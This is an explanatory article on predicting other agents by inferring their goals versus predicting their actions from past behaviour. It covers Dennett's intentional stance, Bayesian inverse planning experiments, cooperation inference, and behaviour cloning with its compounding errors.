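# Predicting what other agents intend versus predicting exactly what they will do

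## What it means to predict an agent at different levels

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Researchers in psychology, philosophy, game theory and artificial intelligence study how to predict what other agents will do. Broadly, an observer can either learn which actions an agent tends to take in which situations, or work out what the agent is trying to achieve and expect it to act accordingly. Researchers disagree about which approach is more achievable with the data and computing time an observer has.

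Both approaches are decades old. In 1951 Brown described "fictitious play", in which each player of a game predicts the other's moves from their past frequencies, without considering what the other wants. In 1978 the psychologists Premack and Woodruff reported that a chimpanzee could understand a human experimenter's goals and did more than imitate procedures. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) traces the study of theory of mind to that work. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour.

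### One walk, five descriptions

Suppose a woman gets up from her desk, walks across the room and opens the window because the air is stuffy. An observer can describe and predict her walk at several levels of detail.

| Level | The walk at this level | A prediction at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle movements | Muscles in her calves, thighs and hips contract in sequence | How hard her left calf will push in a tenth of a second |
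| Steps | Her left foot lands by the chair, then her right foot by the rug | Where her next foot will land |
| Route | She passes the table on its left | She will go round the table, not between the chairs |
| Destination | She walks to the window | She will end up at the window |
| Purpose | She wants fresh air | She will open the window, and try the door if the window sticks |

Neuroscientists often use fewer levels. Hamilton and Grafton proposed three (muscle activity, the movement of the body in space and time, and the intended outcome), and studies such as *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions* still start from them. The philosopher Donald Davidson had a similar idea. He imagined someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry sets out his view that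 these are three descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under the first two.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent may take in each situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it over everything the agent has observed and done so far, so a policy can depend on memory. A deterministic policy always gives a single action for each situation. The woman's policy covers far more than this walk, including what she would do if the phone rang halfway or a dog lay asleep in her path. Action-level prediction means predicting her next actions from her past behaviour without representing what she wants. It needs only the part of her policy that applies to situations she is about to meet.

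Her *goal* is what she is trying to bring about, in this case fresh air in the room. Her *intention* is the plan she has committed to, which is to walk to the window and open it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions settle what a person does in a way that desires don't. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone can want clean teeth and believe they need a dentist to get them, but still not move towards the dentist until they intend to go. Her *beliefs* matter because she acts on what she takes to be true. If a decorator painted the window shut last week and she doesn't know it, she will walk there anyway.

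A *reward function* scores outcomes numerically, and it can represent more than a goal can. The simplest kind gives 1 for reaching the destination and 0 for everything else. A richer one also subtracts points for each step, or for waking the dog, and so represents the trade-offs she makes.

Intention-level prediction means predicting an agent by inferring its goal or its plan. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* explains that researchers use "goal recognition" for inferring the final state an agent is after, and "plan recognition" mostly for inferring the sequence of actions still to come. An inferred plan is close to a prediction of actions, much closer than an inferred goal is.

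In one study of walking, people's routes varied less than their footfalls. For *The formation of trajectories during goal-oriented locomotion in humans*, Hicheur, Pham and colleagues (2007) asked six men to walk through a doorway set in 40 combinations of position and direction, three times each, with no instruction about path or speed. Over the 720 walks, the routes to a given doorway stayed on average within about 10 cm of the mean route. When the same man repeated a walk to the same doorway, his footfalls scattered 14 to 22 cm around their average positions, partly because he did not always start with the same foot. In a later virtual-reality experiment, *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, routes also deviated by about 10 cm, and giving the walkers a second mental task did not significantly change the average.

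So an observer who knows which doorway a person is heading for can predict the route well and the footfalls less well. The conditions were easy, though, because the laboratory was uncluttered and everybody knew about the one doorway in advance. A destination also has to include the direction the walker will have to face on arrival. Walkers anticipate this direction, so when people walked to a goal and back in *Walking Paths to and from a Goal Differ* (Sreenivasa, Mombaur and Laumond, 2015), their two paths were 0.5 to 1.9 metres apart.

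### Two claims that sound alike

The claim that intentions are easier to predict than actions can mean two things. One is that observers get intentions right more often, as when an observer predicts where a woman is going more reliably than where her left foot will land. The other is that inferring intentions first makes actions easier to predict. On this reading, an observer who has worked out that the woman is going to the window will predict her steps better, or from less data, than one who predicts them directly from her past steps. People often confuse these two claims, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

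Anyone who can predict an agent's whole route can also predict its destination, so uncertainty about the destination can never exceed uncertainty about the route. This holds only for what the behaviour itself determines, and behaviour does not determine purpose. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of a person in the street who raises a hand, and who could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. An observer might predict the arm's movement to the centimetre and still not know which, so in this case the intention is harder to predict than the movement.

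The second claim needs a different test, in which two methods try to predict the same actions from the same data. An observer who goes by way of goals is in effect computing

P(next action | past) = Σ P(goal | past) × P(next action | goal, past),

where the sum runs over all the goals the observer considers. The first factor is the observer's confidence in each goal. The second is what an agent with that goal would do next, and a good guess at the goal is worth only as much as this second factor allows.

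The AlphaGo example in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how much harder it can be to predict an agent's exact actions than its goal, although the paper uses it for another purpose. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, takes a few words to state. But knowing that goal is almost no help in predicting the next move unless the observer is also very good at Go. The paper's other examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For a thermostat, the rule ("if it's too cold, start heating") and the goal ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally short. For a falling stone, Newton's laws work better than saying that the stone wants to reach the ground.

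*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of methods programs use to model other agents, reports that, with some exceptions, plan recognition predicts future actions less precisely than methods that model actions directly. A plan often specifies only that some steps must come before others, so more than one step could come next.

### Counting policies and destinations

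Identifying an agent's goal can take far less information than identifying its exact policy. Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right in a room of 5 by 5 cells. A deterministic policy without memory assigns one of the four moves to each of the 25 cells, so there are 4²⁵ such policies, about 10¹⁵. Identifying one takes log₂(4²⁵) = 50 bits, the equivalent of 50 yes-or-no answers. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is heading for one particular cell and will stop there, there are only 25 possibilities, and identifying the right one takes log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. If the policy can also depend on the agent's previous move, identifying it takes 200 bits, while identifying the goal still takes about 4.6.

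Suppose the observer watches the agent go from one corner to the opposite one in eight moves. Each move reveals two bits about a single cell. Without further assumptions, the observer still has 34 bits to learn and cannot predict what the agent would do in any of the other 17 cells. But if the observer assumes that the agent has a destination, the observer can infer it from where the agent stopped and predict where the agent will go from anywhere in the room.

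Orseau and colleagues make a very similar comparison in a simulated grid with four coloured balloons. Their "devices" react to which of six kinds of cell is in front of them and which of four moves they made last, so there are 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 10¹⁴) possible rules. Their "agents" have four possible goals, one for each balloon.

The price is that a destination does not predict a single action until the observer adds a planner, a procedure that works out what an agent with a given goal would do from a given place. Orseau and colleagues had to solve the navigation problem for each balloon before they could assign a probability to any move. A common form of planner, which appears in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), is

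P(a | b, g) = exp(−β Q(a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(a′)).

In this formula, b is what the agent believes about its situation, g is its goal, and Q(a) is the estimated number of moves in the best plan that begins with action a. The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the action with the lowest Q. If the agent is in the centre cell and its destination is two cells to the right, the best plan that begins by going right takes two moves, and the best plan that begins with any other move takes four. The formula then gives a 71 per cent chance of going right with β = 1 and a 99 per cent chance with β = 3. Inverse planning runs such a planner backwards to find which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Even a perfect planner can face ties. There are 70 shortest routes from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner, so knowing the destination isn't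 enough to predict which one the agent will take.

The assumption that an agent has a destination can also be wrong. An agent that keeps circling the edge of the room follows one of the 10¹⁵ policies but matches none of the 25 destinations, so an observer who considers only destinations will change their guess at every corner and never be right. Orseau and colleagues describe one such device, which moves along the walls.

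The goal-based account can cover patrolling if it allows more kinds of goal. If the reward function gives 0 for the patrol's move in each cell and −1 for any other move, patrolling becomes the best thing the agent can do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a proof that this construction works for any choice of favoured action in every state. But the reward function now has an entry for each cell, so the observer needs 50 bits again. The saving came from assuming that the agent wants something simple. Abel, Dabney and colleagues also proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), that the usual kind of reward function, which scores each step without regard to what came before, cannot capture some tasks, such as "always go in the same direction", whichever direction that is.

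The grid count also somewhat overstates how hard it is to predict a policy, because it treats all 10¹⁵ policies as equally likely. An observer might instead favour policies that a short computer program can produce, and "run the planner with the top right corner as the goal" is a fairly short program. Orseau and colleagues point out that, by this measure and ignoring computing time, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the code that turns goals into actions.

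### Four senses of "tractable"

The grid count concerns the data an observer needs, which is only one thing people mean when they call a kind of prediction tractable.

Another is *computing time*. Methods that infer goals may have to run a planner once for every goal they consider, as the method in *Temporally extended goal recognition in fully observable non-deterministic domain models* does. An earlier method by Ramírez and Geffner runs one twice per goal. Reasoning about beliefs can be even harder. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* proves that one formal model of this reasoning is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist unless both the number and the size of the events that agents reason about are limited. Predicting actions directly can also be hard. Albrecht and Stone note that fitting a finite automaton (a simple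 machine with a fixed set of internal states) to an agent's behaviour is NP-complete, so this problem probably has no efficient general solution either.

*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data about the behaviour would be enough to determine the answer. If the woman opens the window every afternoon for a year, we may still be unable to tell whether she wants the air or likes to hear the street. Watching more afternoons of the same kind or using a faster computer won't help.

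The last sense is *usefulness for action*, meaning whether the prediction helps the observer decide what to do. A driver needs to know whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, while a colleague who wants to hold a door for her needs to know where she is going. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) addresses this sense by inferring where an opponent in a game is heading and asking under what conditions the inference is worth having. A method can easily do well in one sense and badly in another. For example, a table of past actions takes almost no computing to consult but may take a very long time to fill.

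### Families of agent model

Albrecht and Stone sort the methods into seven families. Policy reconstruction fits a model of the agent's action probabilities to the actions it has taken. Type-based reasoning also predicts actions, but it starts with a set of complete behaviours and shifts its confidence among them. This works quickly if the set includes something close to the true behaviour, but can go badly wrong if it does not. Classification gives the agent a label, such as "aggressive" or "defensive". Plan recognition infers goals and plans, usually with a library of known plans or a planner. Recursive reasoning simulates the agent's own reasoning, including what it thinks the observer is thinking. Graphical models represent the agent's beliefs and preferences as a network, and group modelling treats a team as a unit. These families do not match the split between actions and intentions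 exactly. Albrecht and Stone's policy reconstruction family includes methods that predict an agent's actions by first estimating what it is maximising. A label like "aggressive" is neither an action nor a goal, much like the latent strategies (short learned codes for how an agent is behaving) and scripts (routines followed without planning) that other researchers prefer. A newer survey, *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), includes some of the same families and treats methods that weigh hypotheses about an agent's behaviour as a way of inferring its intentions. The first open problem on Albrecht and Stone's list was how best to combine methods from different families.

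## The case for inferring goals and assuming the agent acts sensibly

A person's goal often stays the same even when obstacles and interruptions change their movements. Supporters of intention-level prediction rely on this stability and assume that the agent will pursue its goal more or less sensibly. Daniel Dennett gave the approach its best-known philosophical defence. Psychologists have since turned it into a mathematical model and compared the model with people's judgements.

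### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. The *design stance* means ignoring the physical makeup and assuming that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. The *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) had already examined systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way.

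To make an intentional prediction, the observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett says the observer should assume the agent knows every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, someone who watched a friend load a gun knows that it is loaded. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. The basic desires include survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and most other desires are for things the agent believes will help satisfy these. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require.

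This method predicts that the woman in the stuffy room will open the window. It needs no observations of her past behaviour, which is an advantage over any method that has to learn her habits first.

The recipe could also "predict" the behaviour of almost anything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we made up the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance adds nothing. But it often lets us make predictions about people, animals and chess computers that we have no other practical way of making.

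Dennett's best-known argument, which develops an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, concerns Martians who can compute the path of every particle, and so can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without treating anyone as having beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they predict the exact motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Dennett argues that they would still miss something objective, which is that countless other finger motions and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Unlike a description of the particles, a description of what the broker is trying to do groups all these together.

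Dennett then sets a Martian against an Earthling in a prediction contest. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear her ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and picking up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after many calculations, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision.

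The argument for inferring goals is that they give good predictions from very little information, and that these predictions hold when the details change. It is not that they are more accurate than exact physical prediction. Dennett's imagined Martian, who predicts behavior from physics alone, loses no accuracy by ignoring goals. A comparison with a different opponent would be fairer, though.

No human observer can predict people from physics, so the realistic alternative to inferring goals is to predict from a record of what the caller did on other evenings. The thought experiment leaves out that alternative. The Earthling also didn't have to infer the caller's plan from behaviour, because the caller announced it.

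Dennett accepts that the intentional stance cannot predict fine detail, such as a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech. But it can support a confident prediction that the trader won't buy utilities today. In chess, it narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. If a position allows 30 legal moves, narrowing them to six equally likely ones removes 2.3 of the 4.9 bits of uncertainty. Dennett counts the lack of detail as a strength, because a prediction that doesn't depend on how people carry something out can be the starting point for the next one. For example, if the US Secretary of State confessed to being a paid KGB agent, we could predict a cabinet meeting, a news conference, editorials about it and letters to the editor about the editorials.

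### Expecting the win without knowing the moves

Chess also provides a more extreme example, in which the observer can predict the result but hardly any of the moves. It comes from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Belief in Intelligence", which readers of the forum LessWrong revisited in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*. A weak player tries to predict a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the move that looks best to them, so in any given position they would guess the same move for Kasparov as for the grandmaster. Yet they can confidently expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not know which way the car will turn next, but knows where it will end up.

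A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that coins, which are presumably not intelligent, behave like this too. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but anybody can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads. That prediction, however, can be calculated from the odds of each toss. If each toss has a 50 per cent chance of heads, 1,000 tosses will produce between 469 and 531 heads about 95 per cent of the time. The weak player's guesses about individual moves are the same for both players, so they can't be combined to predict a win for Kasparov. That prediction has to come from knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is good at it. An agent with a goal also adjusts when something interferes. A driver who meets a closed road will find another one, whereas a coin that has landed heads ten times in a row is no more likely to land tails next.

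So an observer can predict outcomes without being able to predict actions, provided the agent is competent. A beginner wants to win as much as Kasparov does, so knowing a player's goal is not enough to predict who will win. The observer also needs evidence of ability, which usually comes from past results. The Elo rating system used in chess turns these results into a number, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A prediction that Kasparov will win therefore rests partly on his past games. As with AlphaGo, knowing the aim does not help a weak player predict the next move.

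### From actions back to goals

Dennett's recipe works out what an agent in a given position ought to want. Often several goals would be reasonable, and then the observer has to use the agent's actions to choose among them. Inverse planning does this with Bayes' rule, which Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applies as follows:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

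Before seeing any action, the observer lists the possible goals and assigns each a probability. For each goal, a planner finds the shortest route from every position. In Baker's mazes, a straight step counts as 1, a diagonal step counts as √2, and nothing more is added once the agent arrives. The model assumes the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one. The parameter β, from the planner formula given earlier, sets how reliably it chooses well. A detour therefore makes a goal less likely without ruling it out. For each goal, the observer multiplies together the probabilities of the observed actions given that goal, then multiplies the result by the goal's initial probability. Finally, the observer rescales the results across all goals so that they add up to 1.

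Suppose an agent is equally likely to have goal A or goal B. It steps left with probability 0.8 if its goal is A and 0.3 if its goal is B, and for simplicity these probabilities are the same at every step. The agent then steps left three times. Multiplying each goal's initial probability by the probability of three left steps gives 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 for A and 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.0135 for B, so the probability of A is now 0.256 / (0.256 + 0.0135), or about 0.95. The probability that the next step is also to the left is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.775.

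| Left steps seen | Probability that the goal is A | Probability that the next step is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 77.5% |

With more left steps, confidence in the goal would approach 100 per cent, but confidence in the next step could never pass 80 per cent, because even an agent known to be heading for A goes left only four times in five. Longer sequences are even harder to predict. After three left steps, the chance that the next three are all to the left is only 49 per cent.

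An observer who ignored goals would do about as well here. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, divides the number of left steps plus one by the total number of steps plus two, which gives 80 per cent. Inferring the goal helps when the circumstances change. Once the agent draws level with A or meets a wall, the count of past left steps becomes misleading, but the planner can compute a new route.

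### How well the model matches human judgements

In three experiments published in 2009, Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals in this way. In one, 16 participants watched animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The maze had a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, and the 99 animations varied the position of one goal, the alien's path and the moment of the pause. In another experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

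In the last experiment, 23 participants predicted actions. They watched up to four paths from different starting points to the same destination, then rated whether, from a new starting point, the alien would take a direct path or one with a detour. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Path from a new start |
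|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the latest movement points to | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule of thumb in the bottom row came close to the best model on the two goal-judging tasks. It failed mainly where the earlier part of the path mattered. When the alien had walked around the wall instead of taking the shortcut to B through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even if its latest steps suited both equally well. Under the rule of thumb, A and B were about equally likely.

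The model with changing goals did much worse at predicting paths from a new start. When the alien kept making the same unnecessary detour, participants expected it to do so again, as if it meant to stop there on the way. When the alien had turned only to get around a wall, they expected it to go straight to its destination. The model with one fixed goal could not predict unnecessary detours. The model with changing goals treated each detour as a change of mind and so predicted further arbitrary changes. No single model did best on all three tasks, so an observer also has to know what kinds of goal to consider.

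These figures measure agreement with people, not whether people were right. The researchers drew the aliens' paths themselves, so there was no independent agent whose next move the participants could get right or wrong. The experiments are good evidence that people reason somewhat like inverse planners in simple mazes, but weaker evidence that such reasoning predicts behaviour well.

The aliens always knew where everything was. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the model to agents who can be mistaken. In their example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in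 the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants inferred that he liked Mexican food best, even though the Mexican truck wasn't there, and that he had probably expected to find it around the corner.

For a single action, the model works out

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

The student starts in a situation S with beliefs B₀ and desires D. He sees P, which depends on what is in his line of sight, and this changes his beliefs to B₁. He then takes an action A that is sensible given his new beliefs and his desires. The observer sees the action and infers everything else together from it.

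Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 and −0.02. For a version that assumed walking took him no effort, they were 0.75 and 0.10. A rule based on the direction of his movement matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but not on desires (0.62), and it required fitting ten separate weights. In a second experiment, 176 participants inferred where hidden food carts stood from the path of someone who could see them. The full model's correlation was again 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement rule, which used 48 weights in this experiment.

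Two details make the result less impressive. The researchers excluded five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios from the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the fit covers only behaviour that made sense. The close match on desires also came almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

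### Inferring whether someone means to cooperate

An inferred goal can be something other than a place, such as cooperating or competing with a partner. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) modelled players who infer which of the two their partner intends, and tested the model against what real people did next. In these games, two players move circles around a grid at the same time. Players lose a point for each attempted move and earn ten for reaching a square of their own colour. The round ends as soon as either player reaches their square, so both earn the ten points only if they arrive on the same turn. No move is cooperative in itself, because stepping aside might let a partner through in one game and block them in another.

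The model gives each player two ways of planning. A cooperative player imagines a single group agent that controls both circles and maximises

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two players' scores and w is the weight on the first player's. The cooperative player then carries out their own part of the group's plan. A competitive player maximises their own score, on the assumption that the other player will head for a goal and ignore everyone else. Each way of planning makes some moves more likely than others, so Bayes' rule can work back from a partner's moves to their intention. The player then decides how to respond, for example by cooperating with a partner who seems to be cooperating.

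About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. In two of the games, cooperation suited both players, and in the other two a player could gain by competing. The correlation between the model's predictions and how often each pair cooperated was 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. Versions of the model that could only cooperate or only compete did worse in all four games, and their correlations were close to zero in one of the games that rewarded competing.

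This is closer to a test of action prediction than the maze experiments were, because the players were real people making their own choices. But the model's prediction for each round was based on the pair's earlier rounds. A rule such as "they will do whatever they did last time" might also have tracked the rate of cooperation closely, and the researchers compared the model only with its two restricted versions.

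The stronger argument for inferring intentions is that it works in games people have not played before. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* reports that people could infer a partner's intention from a single ambiguous movement and reciprocate it, even when the game changed after every interaction. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, cannot do this because it needs a fixed set of labelled actions. An agent that has learned to pick "cooperate" in one such game has not learned whether to share money in another. In Kleiman-Weiner's evolutionary simulations, cooperation evolved when agents inferred their partners' intentions and preferred to help those who shared their own strategy, even though no two interactions were alike.

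### Goals as short descriptions that carry over

Computer scientists make a similar argument about reward functions. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to estimate the reward function it acts to maximise. They wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function describes a task more briefly than a policy does and carries over better to new settings.

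In the 5 by 5 room, identifying a destination took far fewer bits than identifying a policy, unless the agent was patrolling. Knowing the goal also helps predict what the agent will do when the room changes. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner and always goes right until it reaches the last column, then up to the top right corner. Someone then puts a bookcase in the cell just below that corner. An observer who has learned only the agent's old moves will expect it to walk up to the bookcase and stay there, while one who knows the destination will expect it to reach the corner along the top row.

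The rationality assumption makes this possible. Baker points out that earlier probabilistic methods for recognising goals needed someone to supply the probability of each action under each goal, or to estimate it from a large set of recorded actions. A planner can calculate these probabilities even for a maze that nobody has walked through.

The observer still needs an accurate picture of the new surroundings and has to know that the agent has noticed the bookcase. The observer must also infer the right goal. Behaviour often fits several reward functions equally well, and some that lead to the same actions in the old room may lead to different actions in the new one.

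### When people don't act sensibly

One objection is that people are not rational. They forget things, put things off and take the long way home out of habit. An observer who asks which goal would make these actions sensible may infer a goal the person doesn't have.

Some behaviour that looks irrational is only ill-informed. Walking past one lunch to look at a less appealing one seems foolish until we realise that the student hoped to find a third. Letting the agent have false beliefs accounts for cases like this. The noise setting, β, accounts for occasional slips but not for a consistent mistake, because at any positive value of β the formula never makes a worse action more likely than a better one. If a commuter takes the slower road every night, the observer has to conclude that the commuter either is choosing almost at random or wants something on that road. Similarly, in Baker's first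 maze experiment, the model with one fixed goal could explain detours only as noise, so it fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals.

The standard reply is to model *bounded planning*. The observer still assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal, but also that its planning is limited. The agent might look only a few steps ahead, stop searching early, or give too much weight to immediate rewards. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' competitive player has a similar limit, since it assumes that its opponent isn't thinking about it at all. If an agent walks into a dead end on the direct line to the window, an observer who assumes bounded planning can still infer that it may want to reach the window. An observer who assumed perfect planning would wrongly count the dead end as evidence for some other goal, because a perfect planner would have gone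 round.

This reply has a drawback, which the earlier example shows. Suppose the observer allows for a third possibility, that the agent wants B but plans so badly that it steps left with probability 0.8, just as an agent heading for A would. The initial probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B with good planning and 0.1 for B with bad planning. After three left steps, the probability of A is about 81 per cent instead of 95. Further left steps can never raise it above 83 per cent, because a bad planner who wants B is just as likely to take them. The probability that the next step is left hardly changes, at 78 per cent. The observer can still predict the agent in this setting but is less sure what it wants, which matters as soon as the setting changes.

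The observer also has to decide in advance which of the agent's limitations to consider, and each one adds to the computing needed. Each one also makes the description of the agent longer, when goals were attractive because they were brief, and a goal with a long enough list of quirks can reproduce any policy. Even then, there may be no fact of the matter about what the agent believes and wants. Dennett argues that this is so when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, and he concedes that the intentional stance does not clearly settle such cases.

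Baker and colleagues defend the assumption of rationality more narrowly. They suggest that people may plan well when moving through space to reach food, which is an ancient problem, even if they plan badly in the settings that behavioural economists study. Observers may then make mistakes by assuming rationality in those other settings too. If so, inverse planning should work better on someone crossing a car park than on the same person choosing a pension.

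## The case for predicting actions straight from past behaviour

An observer with records of how thousands of people chose their pensions can predict what the next customer will choose without deciding whether any of them chose sensibly. Supporters of action-level prediction think this is usually the better way to predict an agent when there are enough records. Brown's fictitious play, introduced in 1951, predicts an opponent's next move from counts of their past moves. Current versions train neural networks on recorded actions, sometimes millions of them.

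### Why leave goals out?

Observers can see actions but not goals, so a prediction about what someone will do is much easier to check than a guess about what they want. A record of someone's walk, for example, contains every step but not the person's goal. An observer who predicts the next step finds out a moment later whether the prediction was right, and can use each mistake to improve the model.

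Inferring goals first also adds a stage at which the prediction can go wrong. In the earlier example, an agent heading for A stepped left 80 per cent of the time and an agent heading for B did so 30 per cent of the time. Suppose these figures come from a planner that is wrong about this particular agent, which steps left 60 per cent of the time. After 100 steps, 60 of them left, an observer who infers goals is 99.98 per cent sure that the agent wants A, and so still gives the next left step a probability of 0.8. If the agent continues this way, more data will only make the observer surer that it wants A. Laplace's rule gives 61/102, or about 60 per cent, and gets closer to the true rate as the steps accumulate.

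An observer infers the goal from past behaviour, so the inferred goal can't contain any information about the next action that the behaviour doesn't, and it may well contain less. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, an observer therefore loses nothing by predicting actions directly from past behaviour. But real observers have limited data, and the case for inferring goals is strongest when observations are few or the surroundings have changed.

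A direct model also needs no assumption about rationality. If a commuter takes the slower road every night, the model predicts the slower road without having to explain the choice.

### Behaviour cloning

The standard way to build such a model is behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce an agent's recorded action in each recorded situation. Researchers collect N pairs of a situation s and the action a that the agent took in it, and adjust the model to minimise

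−(1/N) Σ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to that action. This quantity is the *log loss*. It is 0 if the model gave every action a probability of 1. An action to which the model gave 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 1 per cent adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

If the model is a table with a row for each situation, it can do no better than copy the observed frequencies, and it gives no prediction for a situation with no records. A neural network can do better because it tends to treat similar situations alike. Much of the theory comes from robotics, where engineers want a machine to act like a human demonstrator. An observer who only wants to predict the demonstrator can train the same model and use its probabilities.

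### How small errors compound

Predicting one step and then seeing what really happens is much easier than predicting a hundred steps in a row. In a long forecast, the model has to treat its earlier predictions as if they had come true, so one wrong step puts the imagined agent somewhere the real agent never went. The training data may not cover that place, which makes the next prediction more likely to be wrong.

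Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a model is wrong with probability ε at each step, as measured in situations the agent itself gets into. The model can first go wrong at any of the T steps, and it may then be wrong at every remaining step, which could be nearly T more. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach the order of T × ε × T = T²ε, rather than Tε.

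Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an exact formula for one simple case, which they take from earlier work by Kääriäinen. It fits a model that predicts whether a lamp is on by looking at the moment before. The lamp in fact stays on throughout. The model copies the previous state but slips with probability ε and predicts the opposite. If it always sees the lamp's real previous state, it makes Tε mistakes on average. If it sees only its own previous prediction, one slip makes it predict "off" at every step until another slip happens to put it right. The expected number of mistakes is then

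T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε.

| Steps | Error per step | Mistakes if the model sees the real lamp | Mistakes if it sees its own predictions | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

Although the model is 99 per cent accurate one step at a time, at 1,000 steps it is wrong nearly half the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. T²ε is then far above 1,000, the maximum possible number of mistakes, so it guarantees nothing.

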